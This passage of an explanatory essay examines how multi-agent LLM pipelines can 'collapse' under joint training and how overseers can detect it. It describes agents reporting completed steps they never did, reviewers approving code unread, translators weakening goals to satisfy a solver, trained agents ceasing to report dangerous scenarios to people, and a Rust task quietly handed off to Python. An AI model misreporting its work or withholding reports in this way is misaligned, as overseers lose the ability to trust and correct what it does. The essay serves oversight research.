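On solar, a compiler, the team with the same model finished 20.4 points behind. Part of the loss came from its main agent, which added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line in the language. The agent ran 27 tests after the change but didn't notice the error, because all of them used one-line programs. Subagents are riskier when the parts of a program depend on each other, because one careless edit can break work that several agents have finished.

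Lyu and colleagues also tested other models in Claude Code with the same permission to delegate, and Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never started a subagent on delta or solar. This would count as serial collapse only if their developers had meant them to delegate on such tasks. Delegating might have improved their scores, since Claude Opus 5.5 used subagents on both tasks and scored at least 12.6 points higher than it did alone, though each setting was run only once.

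## What does collapse mean for people who oversee a pipeline?

Test scores can show whether delegation improves performance, but a person who has to approve an agent team's work also needs to know how the team did it. That person usually can't redo the job, so if an orchestrator and its subagents write 10,000 lines of code, the practical way to check the work is to read the plan, the instructions and the reports. This works only if those messages affect the result. After a collapse, the agents may still produce sensible messages that no longer have any effect.

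### Supervising the process

*The spectrum* (2022), from the nonprofit research lab Ought, contrasts two ways to build and judge an AI system. Supervising outcomes means adjusting every part based on how well the whole system performs, while supervising the process means judging each part by whether it does the right thing for its role. Engineers' confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope was based on process. They expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

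Ought applies the same idea to reviewing scientific literature. To help someone decide whether to take an iron supplement, a system could clarify the question, search for studies, check each study's participants and methods, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. A person can check any of these steps without knowing whether the supplement will work.

According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, cited an earlier post by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought when he discussed process-based supervision, but said he got the idea mainly from the researcher Paul Christiano. The proposal depends on factored cognition, which means breaking a long task into short subtasks that each make sense on their own. People can then demonstrate these or give feedback on them. Either the designer or the system can split the task, since choosing subtasks is also a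 subtask.

The proposal has two main attractions. First, it can be used when outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years. Second, training on outcomes rewards a system for raising the measured result by any available means, including tampering with the measurement. A part rewarded only for doing its own step well has less to gain from this.

All of this assumes that the work happens in the visible steps, but training could undermine that assumption. Engineers can almost always improve a chosen metric by training all the parts end to end, but Ought warned that this "messes with the meaning of the components" until nobody can interpret them separately. Its example is MuZero, a game-playing program with one network that looks like a model of the game. Training adjusts that network together with two others to maximize reward, so the network need not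 represent the game in a way a person could interpret.

Jointly trained language models carry the same risk, and it is harder to notice when the instructions are in English. People can see that they don't understand a list of numbers, but an English instruction still reads normally after it has stopped affecting the worker.

### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

Suppose a company wants a program that exports its customer list but leaves out anyone who has asked the company to delete their data. A planner writes the steps, a coder writes the program, and a reviewer checks the code against the request. All three learn from one reward, the share of automated tests that the program passes. By mistake, none of the tests includes a customer with a pending deletion request. A person reads the agents' messages and decides whether to use the program.

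Each form of collapse would mislead that person in a different way:

| Form of collapse | In this pipeline | The overseer's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Control returns to the manager at every step | The planner sends a new instruction after every line of code | Approving an opening plan that later instructions replace |
| One worker does the whole task | The coder plans, writes and checks everything in its own working notes | Checking messages between agents, where few decisions remain |
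| The workers become alike | The reviewer misses the same mistakes as the coder | Counting the review as a second opinion |
| The worker ignores its instructions | The coder writes the same program whatever the plan contains | Taking a careful plan as evidence of a careful program |
| The manager solves the task itself | The planner works out the program and sends finished code | Looking for the important decisions in the coder's messages |
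| The worker is idle or copies | The reviewer approves everything | Treating approval as evidence |

Some of these transcripts would make a careful reader suspicious. A blank review, like the blank replies in ReMA, is obviously worthless, and when the manager's instruction contains the whole program, the reader can see that the manager, not the worker, wrote it.

In the most misleading transcript, the messages would be specific and consistent with each other, and every test would pass. For example, the planner includes a step to leave out customers with pending deletion requests. The coder reports that it has completed the step, but its program has no such filter. The reviewer then writes that the export correctly leaves out those customers, basing its comment on the plan instead of the code. Someone who read only the messages would approve a program that exports data the company should have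 deleted.

This can happen without any agent intending to deceive anyone. The program earns the same reward with or without the filter, so training gives the agents no reason to keep the plan, the code and the review connected.

A messier transcript can be better evidence that a review mattered. If the reviewer names a customer whom the program exports by mistake and the coder then changes the relevant line, the review clearly affected the code. Avalon-M1's records include exchanges like this. In one software task, a specialist acting as test engineer traced a failing test to a teammate's function and proposed a fix. The teammate applied it and reported a score of 36 out of 37. Zarov and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, so it does not show how often reviews have this effect.

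### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares the plans three language models wrote with the actions they took. The tests covered household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). In the main condition, a model wrote a plan, then worked one action at a time with the plan in view. A program counted the plan as followed if it could match every checkable step to an action in the declared order, even if the model took extra actions between steps.

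The table gives the percentage of runs that followed the plan.

| Environment | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for the first three environments, but that range leaves out Gemma's 12.1 percent. Models followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

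Departing from a plan can be the right decision, as when an agent that planned to fetch a mug from the cupboard sees one on the table and takes it. But a person who approved the plan has not approved what the agent did instead.

The plans also had little effect on success. Oota and colleagues ran the same models without a plan, and adding one changed the success rate by between −2.4 and +4.4 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and environment. Plans that scored higher didn't reliably lead to success either. A language-model judge rated DeepSeek's ALFWorld plans in the main condition 2.84 out of 3 on average, but the agent completed only 48 percent of the tasks. Across all the planning methods tested there, the correlation between plan score and task success never exceeded 0.18.

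People may find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two people checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, and an overseer reading the same records would face the same difficulty.

Results improved when ordinary program code enforced the plan's structure. In one version, an orchestrator divided the task into subgoals and the program sent them to workers in order. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48 to 84 percent in ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 percent in SWE-bench Verified. Even with this method, the three models completed every step of their plans in only 30 to 41 percent of ALFWorld tasks before they reached the limit on their work.

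This study shows that plans and actions can already differ before joint training starts. It is not evidence of collapse, because nobody trained the models during it. If the plan hardly affects success, rewarding success does little to train the agent to follow the plan more closely.

### Plans that satisfy a solver but not the request

Training widened a similar gap in the system that Zhang, Mao and colleagues built to translate planning problems for a solver. The solver can check only the formal version, not the English request. Suppose someone asks for block A on block B and block B on block C, but the translation includes only the first goal. The solver may return a plan that is valid for the translation but leaves B on the table.

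Zhang, Mao and colleagues measured how often the solver found a plan, and how often the translation also matched the original request.

| Version | Solver finds a plan | Solved and faithful | Share of solved cases that are unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model, prompted without training | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Trained only on solver success | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Full system without its judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
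| Full system: actor, judge and editor | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

The first row comes from a separate comparison with a limit of six solver calls per problem, so the difference between the first two rows is approximate. After training on solver success alone, the solver found more plans, but slightly fewer of them did what the user had asked. In 38 percent of the unfaithful cases, the translation had weakened the goal.

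Of these results, this one is closest to collapse, because training on the final score eroded one part's intended job. But the solver is a fixed program and only the translator learns, so the result does not show two learning agents losing their division of labor.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues also prove a result about pipelines with a repair stage. Suppose an editor can fix every draft in some group in exactly two steps, the solver's final approval earns a reward of 1, and each repair step subtracts 0.1. Every draft in the group then leads to a reward of 0.8, whether or not it matched the request, so a system whose first drafts are always right earns the same as one whose first drafts are always wrong. The indifference argument therefore also applies to the first draft, which an overseer may well read before anything else.

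Their system avoids the problem by rewarding the first draft separately, based on whether the solver accepts it before any repairs. The judge adds a smaller reward for drafts it rates highly. Its ratings might also help an overseer, because among solved cases, faithful translations averaged 0.76 and unfaithful ones 0.48. However, the judge trains only to predict the solver's success, and a perfect predictor would score both groups 1 because the solver succeeded in both. The warning signal could therefore fade as the judge's predictions improve.

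### Fewer reports to people

A person overseeing many agents can't read everything and may rely on the agents to report serious problems. Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1 in three scenarios at ten points between training steps 50 and 200, running each scenario 30 times at each point. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack that would earn credit for a task they couldn't solve.

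The agents refused the harmful acts almost without exception. None took control or joined the attack, and at least 99 percent of engineers refused to sign at every point. Reporting to people changed much more:

| Scenario | Measure | Step 50 | Later steps | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Runs with a report to an inspector or the committee | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 | At most 7% |
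| Doctored report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190 | 53% |
| Cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 | 0% |

Reporting fell and stayed low in two scenarios. In the other it fell and recovered, with no significant change between steps 50 and 200.

When agents report a smaller share of problems, the absence of a report is weaker evidence that a job has none. Suppose one job in ten has a serious problem and agents never raise a false alarm. If they report 77 percent of the problems, about 2.5 percent of the jobs without a report have one. If they report only 3 percent, that figure rises to 9.7 percent, almost the same as the 10 percent rate across all jobs.

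The agents' written reasoning remained informative for longer than their reports. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97 to 100 percent of runs through step 180, although by that step almost none did so. Someone reading the reasoning would have learned of a problem that the agents didn't report. By step 200, the share of runs in which an agent considered it had fallen to 70 percent. From step 186, the agents applying the pressure used a different version of the model, which could explain part of this late drop but not the earlier fall in reporting.

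These results show a related risk rather than collapse, because the specialists were still active and reviewing one another's work. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting fell because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. They also did not train a single agent for comparison, so the decline can't be attributed to the shared reward.

One cooperation experiment suggests that enforcement can help. Agents repeatedly chose how much of their money to put into a common fund. Without punishment, average contributions fell from 81 percent at step 100 to 31 percent at step 150, then recovered to about 50 percent. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94 to 97 percent throughout training. A pipeline could likewise require a report to a person before any job closes. But agents can fill in a required report without checking anything, so the overseer would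 still have to test whether the reports match the work.

### Testing whether a step matters

An engineer can change one part of the pipeline, keep the rest the same, and see whether the messages in a transcript affected the result. Reading the transcript can't settle that question.

| Check | What it can establish | What can confuse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a worker | Whether the pipeline needs that worker on these jobs | The jobs may be too easy, or the other agents may not be used to the replacement |
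| Alter the plan | Whether the worker acts on the altered step | A good worker may correct a bad plan |
| Compare with a single agent | Whether the team is worth its cost | Extra computation can explain a team's lead |
| Track each role's influence during training | When a role starts to lose its effect | A message can be influential and wrong |

When an engineer replaces a worker to test a pipeline, the choice of replacement determines what the test can show. In the customer example, an engineer could replace the reviewer with a program that approves everything. If the results stay the same, the reviewer contributed nothing on those jobs. In a test of this kind, Zeng and colleagues replaced a trained evaluator with a fixed retry rule and lost almost no accuracy at the larger model sizes. Replacing the coder with a capable model that never trained with the team tests whether the planner's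 instructions contain what an outsider needs. If only the original coder can carry them out, the planner and coder may have developed a private code, or the replacement may be less skilled.

Small changes in the score are hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 70 to 65 percent success, an engineer needs about 1,400 jobs for each version of the pipeline. Detecting a drop to 50 percent takes only about 90. Running both versions on the same jobs can reduce these numbers, and comparing the finished programs may reveal a difference that doesn't show up in the score.

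Whether the engineer removes the part before or after training also matters. In the block-stacking task, Zhang, Mao and colleagues found that leaving out any one of the three roles cut success from 71 percent to between 0 and 31.5 percent. But one of those roles, the judge, only provides a training signal and doesn't help choose the final translation. Removing it therefore shows that it helped training, but not that the finished pipeline depends on it.

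An engineer can check whether the coder follows the plan by altering it, starting with a harmless change such as asking for semicolons instead of commas in the exported file. If semicolons appear, the coder acted on that step. It may still ignore the deletion step, so the engineer should also test the steps that matter most. To test the reviewer, the engineer can remove the deletion filter from a correct program and ask for another review. A reviewer that reads the code should object, while the one in the misleading transcript would approve as before.

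Comparing a team with a single agent helps in deciding whether to run a team at all, but it is weak evidence of who does the work. A single longer run recovered about four fifths of Avalon's average gain, even though Avalon's specialists were active. A team that ties with a single agent may therefore have either a working division of labor or a collapsed one.

Tracking an agent's influence can give an early warning of collapse. In ReMA, blocking attention to the reasoner's messages showed that its influence was fading while the team's average score was still higher than before training. An engineer needs access to the model's internals to run this check. The measurement is also less independent if training rewards influence, as it does in Dr. MAMR.

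Engineers can also inspect the runs with the highest scores. Zarov and colleagues took the top three runs in each training environment, rebuilt the finished product from the record of file edits and checked what it did. They found that one server, which the agents had to write in Rust, passed its work to a Python program. They now check the source code and how the agents built it, as well as what the program does. They first found many types of problem by reading the records of runs rather than by reviewing the environments' code, so there is good reason to keep reading those records.

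### Protecting the steps during training

Freezing the worker keeps its responses to instructions from changing, so the planner and the worker can't develop a code together during training. In Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment, this also preserved a division of labor that joint training lost. But freezing the worker doesn't stop the planner from doing the job alone or from learning odd phrasings that happen to work on that worker. Similarly, a frozen reviewer can't learn to approve everything, but a coder that keeps learning may start making the kinds of mistakes the reviewer misses. Freezing either the worker or the reviewer also keeps it from improving.

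Rewarding individual steps gives each role a reason to do its own job. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on judgments of individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but it left open how far this result extends beyond mathematics. Steps in a pipeline can be harder to judge. In ALFWorld, a judge gave DeepSeek's step-by-step plans 2.84 out of 3, and they led to success 64 percent of the time. A method that tried several plans scored 2.53 but succeeded 91 percent of the time. Rewarding plans based on these scores would have favored the less successful method. A judge would be more useful to an overseer if it checked whether the agents' actions match the plan.

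According to a 2025 update to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the proposal is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer approves or rejects each step after considering its likely long-term effects, and later results do not change that step's reward. A planner therefore gets no extra reward for a message that helps the team in ways the overseer can't see. However, the system also misses improvements that only results could reveal. An overseer could still approve a well-written step that the coder ignores, so the pipeline would also need the alteration test.

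Engineers can also leave the messages out of the reward in two ways. One is to avoid scoring how the text reads, so that agents don't learn to write whatever pleases the reader. A reward for results can still change the text, however. In Avalon-M1, the shared reward trains every token, and the agents' reasoning became more clipped over training, though not steadily. Zarov and colleagues measured this by counting how often the words "a", "an" and "the" appeared. They suspect that the deadline encouraged shorter text, but they had no run without a deadline for comparison. Clipped English can also remain readable, so this is only weak evidence that people will become unable to follow the reasoning. Engineers could penalize unreadable text, but *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* proved that suppressing drift lowers the expected reward.

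The other way is to exclude the message tokens from the training update, so the final score does not directly reinforce their wording. This limits how much the planner can learn about giving good instructions. The messages may still change, because the same weights usually produce an agent's messages and its other work. ReMA and Avalon-M1 both train on their agents' messages, so their results don't show how well excluding them would work.

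In the customer example, a simpler fix would be to include customers with pending deletion requests in the tests, so that the reward depends on the step the overseer cares about. This works only for requirements that someone has thought to test.
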